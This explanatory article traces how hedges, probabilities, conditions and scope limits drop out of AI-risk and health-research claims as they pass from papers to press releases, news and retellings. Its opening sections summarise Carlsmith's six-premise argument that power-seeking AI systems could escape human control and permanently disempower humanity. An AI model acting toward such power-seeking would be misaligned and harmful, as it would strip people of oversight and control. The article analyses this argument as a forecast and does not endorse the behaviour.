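# How hedged AI risk arguments lose their qualifiers as they spread

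## What are the qualifiers in a claim about AI risk, and what changes when one is dropped?

A qualifier is any part of a claim that narrows what the writer asserts. Researchers who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually qualify their claims. They write that a system "may" behave in a certain way, that an outcome has a one-in-twenty chance, that it will follow only if several other things happen first, or that a behaviour appeared in a test designed to provoke it.

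Most people never see the paper that first makes a claim about AI risk. They read the claim in a news story, headline, social media post or chatbot's answer, which are all much shorter than the paper and have to leave something out. A sentence that loses its qualifiers usually still reads as good English, so readers can't tell from it that anything is missing. This is a serious problem for claims about future AI. Readers can check a claim about last year's rainfall against the records, but much of the debate over AI risk concerns events that have not happened, and probabilities and conditions are a large part of what researchers can offer about those events.

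### Five kinds of qualifier

A hedge is a word, such as "may", "could" or "suggests", that lowers the certainty a writer expresses. A probability puts a number on the uncertainty. A condition is the "if" part of a claim, on which the rest depends. A scope limit specifies which cases the claim covers, and a status label identifies the claim as a measurement, a forecast, a scenario or a thought experiment.

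All five occur in one much-quoted work, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which examines the argument that AI systems might escape human control and permanently strip humanity of power. Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. By "existential catastrophe" he means, loosely, an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. The table paraphrases five of his claims and shows each with its qualifier removed.

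| Qualifier | The claim with it | The claim without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Very capable AI agents with flawed objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over people. | Very capable AI agents with flawed objectives would have reasons to seek power over people. |
| Probability | Power-seeking AI has about a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. | Power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. |
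| Condition | If such systems are feasible, in demand and much harder to build safely than unsafely, there is a 65% chance that some will do over $1 trillion of damage by 2070. | There is a 65% chance that AI systems will do over $1 trillion of damage by 2070. |
| Scope limit | The 5% covers catastrophes in which AI systems take power that nobody meant them to have. | The 5% covers AI catastrophes. |
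| Status label | The 5% is one person's unstable, subjective estimate. | The 5% is a forecast. |

The harm differs from row to row. Dropping "plausibly" makes the writer sound surer, and many readers would hardly notice. Replacing "5%" with "could" does more harm, because "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 60% chance. Carlsmith gave numbers partly for this reason, preferring them to phrases like "significant risk". Dropping a condition distorts the number most. Carlsmith's 65% assumes that three earlier things have already happened. By his own figures, the chance that all three happen and the damage then follows is 13.5%, so quoting the 65% without its condition makes the risk look almost five times as large.

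Losing a qualifier can also make a danger look smaller. Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people and cases in which misaligned systems cause disaster without seeking power. He also called the figure a lower bound for the kind of catastrophe he did consider, because that catastrophe could happen even if some steps of his argument failed. For example, someone might build the dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. A reader who takes 5% as the total risk from AI therefore underestimates the risk his reasoning implies.

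Sympathetic and careful readers drop qualifiers too. *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a condensed version of Carlsmith's report, posted on the discussion site Effective Altruism Forum, states that advanced AI "has a roughly 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070". The writer kept "roughly" and the date, and mentioned that Carlsmith later raised his estimate. The sentence omits only the restriction to power-seeking, though the title partly makes up for it.

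### One argument, several numbers

The 5% comes from multiplying six probabilities. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. His argument for how such systems would lead to catastrophe has six premises, and he gives each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. The first column of figures below is his, and the other two follow from it by multiplication.

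| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Chance that all premises so far hold | Chance of catastrophe if all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
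| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

If a reader takes the first premise as given, perhaps because AI progress since 2021 has convinced her, the risk is the 5% total divided by 0.65, or about 8%. If she grants the first three, the risk is the product of the last three numbers (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), or about 25%. Carlsmith's estimate for each step is the same in every case. All three figures are correct reports of his argument if they are stated with their conditions, but someone who hears only the number can't tell which premises, if any, it takes as given. A government deciding what to do once such systems exist needs the 8% figure, and engineers who have already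 concluded that the safe version is much harder to build need the 25% figure.

The division is exact only if someone learns that a premise is true and learns nothing else. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, the later steps have more than forty years to happen before 2070, so the other five numbers would need rethinking. An appendix to the report shows how sensitive these estimates are to what has already been assumed. There Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reaches about 5%. He gives the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems 40% in the long version and 35% in the short one, despite nearly identical wording, because in the long version he has already assumed strong incentives to build. Without those incentives, he thinks fewer unsafe systems would look worth using.

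Carlsmith acknowledged that his result was rough. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending in part on his mood. He doubted that he had worded the premises precisely enough to "forecast" in the sense used in prediction markets, where someone must be able to settle each bet. Using many premises may also lower the total, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. Carlsmith acknowledged this worry but answered that using few premises can make it hard to see how many separate things must go right, or wrong, for the conclusion to hold.

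The date of an estimate is also a qualifier. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to above 10%, so a writer who now gives 5% as his view is years out of date. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "significant (read: double-digit)" probability that the technology being built by leading AI companies such as Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. He didn't limit that estimate to 2070 or state any premises for it there. The three figures can't be read as a rising series, because only the first two answer the same question, and "double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%.

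### What linguists and sociologists noticed first

The study of such wording is older than the debate about AI. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, started from everyday categories with blurred edges, such as birds, where most people find a robin a better example than a penguin. He used "hedges" for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", so a hedge can sharpen a claim ("strictly speaking") as well as soften it ("sort of", "roughly"). One of his examples, "Loosely speaking, a whale is a fish", becomes false if "loosely speaking" is dropped.

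Lakoff was writing about ordinary language. The early landmark for scientific claims is *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), which draws on the two years Bruno Latour spent watching researchers work in a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. It sorts the statements found there into five types. Type 1 is open speculation. Type 2 draws attention to the evidence, or to the lack of it. Type 3 comes with a source or a phrase such as "is generally assumed". Type 4 is the bare assertion of a textbook, and type 5 is a fact so familiar that insiders don't bother to state it. Latour and Woolgar called the attached phrases "modalities". Removing the modality turns "the structure was reported to be X" into "the structure is X".

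In a laboratory, dropping a qualifier is often legitimate because new evidence has settled the dispute. A careless retelling drops the same qualifier without any new evidence. Latour and Woolgar also warned against judging a claim's certainty from its wording alone, since a citation may weaken the claim by showing that someone had to establish it, or strengthen it by showing that someone has.

Fahnestock (1986), in *Accommodating Science*, compared research reports in the journal *Science* with articles on the same findings in a popular magazine from the same publisher. A biologist who had found a flesh-eating tropical bee wrote that the bees "appear" to break flesh down with a secretion, and that their comings and goings suggested they passed the food on to nest-mates. The magazine stated both as fact. Fahnestock's most serious case is a 1980 paper by two psychologists, Camilla Benbow and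 Julian Stanley, on boys' and girls' scores in mathematics tests. They wrote "We favor the hypothesis that" the difference in achievement results from superior male ability, and they added in a separate sentence that their data fitted numerous other explanations. *Newsweek* quoted the second half of the first sentence accurately but presented it as their conclusion. It left out the status label, "We favor the hypothesis that", and the caveat, the separate sentence warning how far to rely on the finding.

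Fahnestock chose her pairs by hand, so they show that qualifiers disappear in this way, but not how often. She was also wary of judging a claim's certainty by its wording alone. When James Watson and Francis Crick wrote in their first paper on DNA that a possible copying mechanism had "not escaped our notice", their readers recognised that the modest phrase carried an enormous claim. Anyone who counts hedges therefore has to allow for readers who don't take them at face value.

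### When a shorter version is fair

Leaving things out is not a fault in itself. Fahnestock quotes Albert Einstein, who said that popular science writers fail in one of two ways. They hide the core of the problem and give readers the illusion of understanding, or they give an expert account that readers can't follow. A news story that included all of Carlsmith's footnotes would fail in the second way.

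A usable test for cutting a qualifier is whether the long version would surprise someone who had read only the short one, in a way that matters to a decision. Readers lost nothing when the magazine changed the bee's "mandible" to "jaw". Cutting Carlsmith's sixth premise is also fair for most purposes, because including it only lowers the product from 5.4% to 5.1%. Cutting the three conditions attached to his 65% is unfair, because it would mislead anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

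How much a dropped qualifier matters can depend on the reader. The *Statement on Superintelligence* publicly calls for a prohibition on developing AI far beyond human ability, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for going ahead. The summary "Campaigners want superintelligence banned" is good enough for someone who wonders what the campaign opposes today, but someone deciding whether to sign also needs to know the conditions for lifting the ban. In the discussion under his 2025 post, Carlsmith explained that he had held back from signing mostly because of the second condition, since he wanted to think through what kind of public support a safe technology ought to need.

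The test also catches omissions that a search for false statements would miss. The biologists who found that cheetahs are genetically very alike also named four other wild mammals with low variation, including the moose and the polar bear. The popular version compared cheetahs only with specially bred laboratory mice. As Fahnestock observes, its writer said nothing false. The comparison was enough for most readers, but an official ranking species for protection would have overestimated how unusual the cheetah is.

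### Fidelity and truth

A short version can pass this test and still be wrong about the world, because it may faithfully report a forecast that turns out far too high or too low. Conversely, a journalist who wrote in the summer of 2021 that Carlsmith put the risk above 10% would have misreported him, even though he raised his estimate above that figure the following spring.

People who disagree with a forecast need its premises and conditions to say where they differ. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI safety, Rohin Shah put his own numbers into Carlsmith's premises and got 3%, then moved to about 4% because he thought he had set the fourth premise too low. He attributed the remaining gap from Carlsmith's 5% mainly to being more hopeful about possible remedies. Nate Soares, another commentator, expected the technology considerably sooner than Carlsmith did. If they had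 seen just the 5% figure, they could only have called it too high or too low.

It is also easier to check whether a story reports a paper faithfully than whether the paper's estimate is right. Anyone can compare a headline with a paper today, but we won't know what happens by 2070 for decades, and even then a single outcome will hardly settle whether 5% or 10% was the better estimate. Evidence that qualifiers go missing is not evidence about the size of the risk. A distorted story may, by luck, be closer to the truth than its source, but it will still have given its readers the wrong reasons.

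### The usual route

A claim typically passes from the paper to its abstract, then to a press release, a news story, a headline, a social media post and, increasingly, an AI-generated summary. Some AI claims skip stages. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, appeared on its own website, where journalists and social media users could pick it up directly. Researchers have measured the loss of qualifiers along this route mostly in health news, but it can start before a journalist is involved. Carlsmith's abstract keeps the six premises, the year 2070, the words "rough subjective" and the restriction to catastrophes "of this kind". It omits the range from 1% to 40%, the remark that 5% is a lower bound, and the advice to hold the numbers "very lightly", which appear in the final section, some fifty pages later.

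## Where between the research paper and the news story are caveats lost?

Researchers based mainly at Cardiff University in Wales compared news stories about health research with the texts that usually come before them, the research paper and the press release that a university or journal sends to reporters. They wanted to see at which step a claim grew stronger, and whether journalists deserve the blame they often get when a cautious finding turns into a confident headline. Most of the evidence about this route comes from the Cardiff group's studies or from attempts to repeat them.

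### Comparing the paper, the release and the story

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected the 462 health-related press releases about published studies that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers themselves and 668 national press stories. Coders looked for three kinds of statement: advice to change behaviour, claims that one thing causes another, and claims about people in research on animals, cells or simulations.

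The causal claims came from correlational studies, which show that two things occur together but not why. If people who drink more wine get cancer more often, the cause may be the wine or something else about wine drinkers. Coders ranked the main claim of each text on a seven-point scale, where "associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "increases cancer risk". They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than anything in the paper's abstract or discussion, so a writer who only deletes "might" has exaggerated. The claims about people show whether writers dropped a limit on scope, since leaving out "in mice" widens the finding to humans.

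The group repeated the exercise twice. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) coded 534 press releases from leading journals, including the *Lancet*, *Nature* and the *BMJ*, and 582 news stories. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) examined 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 from the same 20 universities as before.

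| Releases from | Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated, if the release did | Stories that exaggerated, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Universities, 2011 | Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Universities, 2011 | People, from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
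| Journals, 2011 | Cause | 21% | 80% | 26% | 10.9 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Cause | 27% | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | People, from non-human research | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by its odds in another, so 1 means no difference. In the second row, 81% of stories contained exaggeration when the release did, so the odds were 81 to 19, or about 4.3. When the release did not, the odds were 18 to 82, or about 0.22. The odds ratio is therefore roughly 20, although exaggeration was only four and a half times as likely (81% versus 18%). Likewise, the journals' odds ratio of 10.9 for causal claims reflects a rate about three times as high, and their 2.4 for advice reflects a rate not quite twice as high. Some of the ratios are also very imprecise. For the ratio of 56,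 the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) runs from 15 to 211.

Where most of the exaggerated stories came from depends on how many releases exaggerated, as well as on the odds ratios. Multiplying the rates in the table by the number of stories in each group gives a rough answer for 2011. About 70% of the stories that exaggerated a university's causal claim followed a release that had already done so, compared with about 55% for journals. In the remaining cases, the claim grew stronger after the release, or perhaps came from a second release about the same paper. So causal claims lost their hedges mainly in the press release, but often elsewhere too.

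The results for advice are much less certain. In the 2014–15 data, stories exaggerated advice slightly less often when the press release had done so, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their measure was partly at fault. If a paper linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist added that readers still shouldn't eat too much of it, the coders would count the addition as exaggerated advice because the paper gave none, even though it makes the story more cautious.

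The share of press releases that presented animal findings as human ones fell from 36% to 21% between the two university samples. Researchers and press officers had told the Cardiff group that one reason for not mentioning the animals was to avoid drawing attention to animal laboratories. During 2014 most of the universities signed an agreement to be open about animal research, including in their press releases, and Bratton and colleagues think this probably explains the fall. If they are right, many of these caveats were left out for reasons that had little to do with hype, and the agreement restored some of them.

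All three studies treat the paper as the standard, so they can't detect exaggeration in the paper itself. Bratton, Adams and colleagues later examined 168 papers based on correlational evidence and estimated that 40% already made causal claims (*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 2020). Under the three studies' method, a press release that copied one of those claims would have counted as accurate.

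Scientists also share responsibility for the releases, because they usually draft them with university press officers and approve the final text. Sumner and colleagues therefore placed most of the responsibility on the scientific authors. The journal results fit this view, since authors tend to have less say in a journal's release than in a university's, and the journals exaggerated less often. Sumner and colleagues suggested that the journals may also have exaggerated less because a handful of elite journals compete less for attention than universities do.

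### What happens to caveats

A story can keep the word "might" and still omit the sentence explaining why the evidence is weak. To study such caveats, Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal data from 2011, for a total of 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories. One caveat they give as an example is that more research is needed to find out whether vitamin D itself prevents bowel cancer or whether people with more of it are just healthier in general.

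Caveats appeared in only 15% of the press releases that gave explicit advice (29 of 188) and 14% of those about correlational research (62 of 428). The coders didn't count caveats in the papers, so these figures don't show what share of the papers' caveats reached the releases. But the problem of inferring cause from correlation affects nearly every correlational study, so most of the 428 releases would have benefited from a caveat about it.

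When the release contained a caveat about cause, 46% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with 10% when it didn't, so journalists occasionally added the caveat themselves. For caveats about advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%. These percentages correspond to odds ratios of 7.6 for cause and 9.5 for advice, though the paper's abstract gives about 9.5 for both. Caveats are therefore lost both in press releases, most of which lack them, and in news coverage, where more than half of the stories leave out a caveat that the release included.

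Press officers may leave caveats out because they fear losing coverage, but the data give little support to that fear. Of the releases with a caveat about cause, 63% led to at least one news story, against 47% of those without. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% with and 56% without. Only 29 releases had a caveat about advice, though, so the true difference could lie anywhere from 28 percentage points lower to 12 points higher, and a modest loss of coverage could easily go undetected.

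Exaggerated press releases weren't clearly more likely to get news coverage either. Among the 2011 university releases, 57% of those with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues report one exception, a Dutch study of 129 university releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. They also describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose between releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect the choices, and the trainees mostly said they chose based on the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

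### Does changing the release change the news?

The Cardiff group's comparisons of press releases and news stories are correlational, as the group acknowledged. When the first results appeared, Matt Shipman, a press officer at North Carolina State University, told National Geographic that a researcher who tends to exaggerate may do so both when helping with the release and when talking to reporters. The story would then match the release even if the reporter had never read it.

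To test for cause, researchers have to alter some releases and leave others alone. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) did this with 312 real draft releases, which nine British press offices at journals, universities and research funders sent in shortly before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups. For the first, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, with "may" or "associated with" for correlational studies and direct causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press officers could refuse the changes. The researchers then searched the news for coverage and found 2,257 stories.

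When the researchers compared the groups as randomised, the differences were small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and in 52% when they had not. The main claims in the text matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of stories, respectively, and 15% and 10% of stories contained a statement about cause and effect. Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant.

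The trial produced only a small difference in wording between press releases that got suggestions from the researchers and those that didn't. Many press officers had already become more careful, so 82% of the releases about correlational studies had a cautious main claim without the researchers' help. In the groups that got suggestions, the figure was only 91%, because press officers accepted just some of them (41% of those for headlines, about 60% of the others).

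Adams and colleagues therefore also sorted the releases by what they finally contained. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32% when it didn't. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories if the release had one and in under 1% if it had none. These gaps are much larger, but this comparison is no longer randomised. Offices that add caveats may differ from other offices in many ways, so Shipman's objection applies again.

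The two analyses can be reconciled. About 40% of the releases in the groups that got the cause-and-effect suggestion ended up with such a statement, against 17% in the others. If a fifth of stories repeat such a statement from the release, that 23-point gap between releases should produce a gap of about five points between stories, which is what the randomised comparison found. The trial is therefore consistent with releases affecting the news, but the groups became too similar for a trial of its size to establish that effect. Neither suggestion measurably reduced the number of releases that made the news.

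Bratton and colleagues found causal overstatement in 28% of relevant university and *BMJ* press releases in the first half of 2014 and in 13% a year later, after the Cardiff group's first paper had drawn wide attention. The rate in news stories fell from 30% to 20%, which could be chance. The rate in releases had been 19% in 2011, so 2014 may have been a bad year. Still, the figures show that writers can produce short, appealing texts without a high rate of overstatement.

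### Evidence that journalists add caution

Much larger comparisons of papers with news, which used language models to score individual sentences, have produced some contrary results. For *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained readers to rate how certain about 2,200 scientific findings sounded, then trained a model on the ratings. They applied it to 6,586 findings that appeared both in a paper's abstract and in a news story about the paper. On average, the news version sounded less certain, even after they controlled for field, journal and readability.

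This conflicts with the Cardiff results less than it seems to, because the Cardiff coders counted only claims that became stronger. In the 2011 university data, 39% of stories strengthened the causal claim, and the other 61% could have matched the paper or softened it. Pei and Jurgens measured the average, which can fall even if many individual claims become stronger.

Pei and Jurgens also measured a broader kind of certainty. A journalist who replaces an exact figure with one introduced by "roughly" lowers this score without misleading anyone about the strength of the evidence. They found that news stories were vaguer than abstracts about numbers, amounts and probabilities, but that journalists more often dropped the researchers' own expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect". Like "We favor the hypothesis that", which *Newsweek* dropped in Fahnestock's example, these phrases mark a claim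 as a hypothesis. A story can therefore lose them and still sound less certain overall. The score may also miss lost conditions, because readers rated fewer than 10% of the conditions in the sample as uncertain, so dropping an "if" would often leave it unchanged.

Counting hedges would not have solved the problem, because the number of hedges in a sentence accounted for only about 30% of the variation in its rated certainty (a correlation of 0.55). Pei and Jurgens give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses a lot of doubt but contains no word from the standard lists of hedges.

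Their method may also have missed some of the worst losses. It identified findings in news stories by looking for words like "find" and "conclude", so it could miss a flat assertion that didn't mention researchers. In Latour and Woolgar's terms, it was more likely to pick up statements that still had a modality attached.

Whether journalists appear to tone findings down or overstate them also depends on which part of the paper their stories are compared with. In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) built SPICED, a dataset of 6,000 pairs of sentences from papers and from news stories or tweets. People rated most of the pairs for how closely the two findings match. The researchers trained a model on these data and used it to match 1.1 million pairs of findings from about 12,000 full papers and 27,000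 news stories. Journalists again toned findings down relative to abstracts, but overstated them relative to the sections where researchers discuss their study's limitations.

Wright and colleagues noted that scientists may write differently in different parts of a paper. If they state a finding boldly in the abstract and cautiously in the limitations section, a news story can be softer than the abstract but stronger than the limitations section. Some of the caution would then be lost within the paper itself, as it was when Carlsmith's abstract omitted his advice to hold the numbers lightly.

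They also found that press releases and science magazines stayed closer to the papers than general news outlets did. On Twitter, organisations' accounts stayed closer to the findings, while verified users and accounts with many followers changed them more. These scores measure any change in information, including harmless simplification.

### Why scope limits may be lost more often than hedges

A claim can become more cautious and less accurate at the same time, as an example from Wright and colleagues shows. A paper linked magnesium in the diet to a lower risk of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death from any cause. A news story reported that magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits". The journalist had added a hedge and removed the list of outcomes. A tweet about the same paper said that magnesium "saves lives", without the hedge or the list.

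Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, measured such changes separately. They asked people with a degree in a relevant subject to judge 837 closely matched pairs from SPICED, 515 involving news and 322 involving tweets. The judges rated the certainty of each sentence on a four-step scale, identified any causal claim, scored how sensational the wording was, and decided which sentence in each pair was more general. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each change. The computer science column combines news and tweets.

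| Change from paper to report | News | Tweets | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% | 42.9% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% | 30.4% |
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% | 43.5% |
| Stronger causal claim | 14.2% | 12.4% | 18.5% |
| Clearly more sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% | 39.9% |

Whether findings gained or lost certainty overall depends on the scale used. When Wührl and colleagues merged the four levels of certainty into just "certain" and "uncertain", 15% of the papers' certain findings became uncertain and 13% of their uncertain findings became certain. Because papers presented most findings as certain, more findings lost certainty than gained it on this two-level scale. On the full scale, more gained certainty than lost it. About 60% of findings changed level, and since 33% became more certain, about 27% must have become less so. The most common change, from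 "somewhat certain" to "certain", is lost on the two-level scale because both levels count as "certain".

Certainty shifted in both directions, slightly more upward than downward, while generality more clearly increased. Pairs that became more general outnumbered those that became less general by 14 percentage points in news and 51 in tweets. This is the best evidence that scope limits are lost more than hedges, though the judges compared generality directly and rated certainty one sentence at a time.

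The difference may arise partly because a hedge takes one familiar word and protects the journalist if the finding turns out to be wrong. A scope limit often involves a technical detail, such as the type of patient or the test researchers used, which the writer must either explain or cut. In one pair, a finding about fathers and adolescents became a statement about parents and kids, which are simpler words. The writer also turned a correlation into a causal claim, but hedged it with "could". Some of the measured loss may be harmless, because the judges saw single sentences and a story can name the relevant group in the next one.

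In computer science, the field closest to AI, reports of findings became more certain in 43.5% of pairs, compared with about 30% in each of the other fields (biology, medicine and psychology). Causal claims also grew stronger more often in computer science. Generality increased less often than in the other fields, so certainty and generality increased about equally often.

That result rests on only 168 pairs, and the judges often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.15 for the certainty of computer science findings and 0.17 for their generality, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Inconsistent judges will record many changes that aren't there, both upward and downward, and the paper doesn't give the share of computer science findings that became less certain. Wührl and colleagues also excluded pairs in which the report was almost identical to the paper, so all the percentages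 exaggerate how often reporting changes a finding.

### News about AI

No study seems to have traced AI papers through press releases to news stories as the Cardiff group did for health research. The 168 computer science pairs come closest, but they don't include press releases and they cover all of computer science. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) reports interviews with specialists in human–computer interaction, who described journalists picking some statements from a release and ignoring others. In one case, a university's release wrongly named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder, although the researcher had told the press officer otherwise. The university retracted the statement, but it stayed in the international news for days. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), an analysis of AI hype, mentions similar worries about AI coverage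 among researchers and developers. These accounts show that such distortions happen in computing too, but not how often.

Most research on AI news examines the stories without the papers behind them, so it can measure tone and sources but not whether a story reports the paper faithfully. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund note in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) that the studies' methods are also hard to compare.

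In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Grand promises were rare and usually filled only a sentence or two connected to someone from the industry. Disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier claims was more common.

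The tone varied greatly with whom the article quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product being discussed, including university researchers working on it, compared with 46% of those that also quoted others and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Some of this difference may reflect the subject more than the sources, since an article about a new product will naturally quote its makers. Costs still dominated in about a fifth of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, because the journalists added their own criticism.

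The study can't show what happened to qualifiers because its coders recorded benefits and costs the same way whether an article called them possible or certain. The only exception was for those an article called unlikely. A cautious tone also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Some of these articles advised readers to lower their expectations of AI only months before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, was harsher about AI coverage. He wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that journalists often take their claims at face value. The American results partly support him, because three-quarters of the articles quoted someone from a company. These results also come from three elite newspapers, which may well be more critical than the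 rest of the media.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their work, journalists presented AI's impact as unavoidable and its course as uncertain, rather than simply hyping AI. Many forecasts about AI depend on whether companies build certain systems and governments allow them, so even a cautious article can lose that condition if it treats AI's impact as unavoidable. Neither this study nor the one by Vicsek and colleagues covers the past three years of AI news.

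The Vicsek study's publicity is a small example of how claims change between paper and news. The researchers counted what newspapers printed and argued that such coverage can influence expectations, investment and regulation, but they didn't measure those effects. Corvinus University of Budapest's press release, *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026), opens with the claim that media framing strongly influences people's expectations about AI's future. Its headline replaces those expectations with the future itself and gives the media as much influence over it as the technology. The games and technology site theGeek then covered the story in *Media Hype and Media Backlash Shape AI's Future*, whose headline kept both changes but softened "as much as" to "almost as much as".

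## Why do qualifiers drop out when people repeat a claim?

Comparing papers, press releases and news stories can show where a claim grew stronger, but not why, because the writers all have deadlines, reputations or employers to think about. Psychologists and economists have removed most of those pressures in experiments that ask volunteers to pass a message on to a stranger. Qualifiers still disappear, even when the volunteers can earn money by being accurate.

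### Bartlett's chains

In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the standard method for studying how a text changes as people retell it. In this method, called serial reproduction, one person reads a text and writes it down from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on, forming a transmission chain. Bartlett's best-known text was a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", which his British participants gradually changed to fit their own expectations.

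Bartlett also asked the same person to recall a text several times. *Bartlett revisited* reports an experiment that compared the two methods using lists of related words. People who recalled a list repeatedly did about equally well each time, but recall fell markedly when the lists passed from person to person. This is probably because someone who forgets a word on one attempt may remember it on the next, while the next person in a chain never sees a word that the previous person left out. Similarly, a blogger who has read only the news story can't restore the "we suspect" that a journalist cut.

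Bartlett's own work seems to have lost a qualifier this way. Ost and Costall write in *Misremembering Bartlett* that psychologists often credit him with showing that memory can never be accurate, although he argued only against the view that it is largely accurate. They add that Bartlett also made some unqualified claims, so later writers may simply have repeated his boldest sentences.

### Passing on messages about risk

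In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) applied Bartlett's method to the disputed risks of triclosan, an antibacterial agent. They ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person read six articles from Google's first page of results, then discussed triclosan with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. There was no time limit, and almost none of the participants had heard of triclosan.

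The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and followed each one along the chains. In a chain they present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. Speakers also introduced seven new pieces of information, two of which reached the end. The chains ended on different subjects, including breastfeeding, environmental damage and protests by Greenpeace.

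Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. The curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that about 24% of the alarming statements were left by the tenth person in the chain, but only 11% of the reassuring ones. Speakers who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to make the message more alarming, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then shifted their views a little under halfway towards the overall balance of what they had heard.

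In a computer model of these two tendencies, a balanced message became alarming when it passed among worried people and reassuring when it passed among relaxed ones. The real participants started out fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, at about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tilt towards danger may therefore partly reflect their starting views, rather than a general preference for bad news.

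Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether the tilt toward negative statements is greater for risks that people dread. Their 154 participants wrote messages in 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Averaged over all positions in the chains, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy that took a side were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the others. Jagiello and Hills concluded that it rises faster for dreaded risks, but their test found no difference between the two trends. The question remains open because the study had so few chains.

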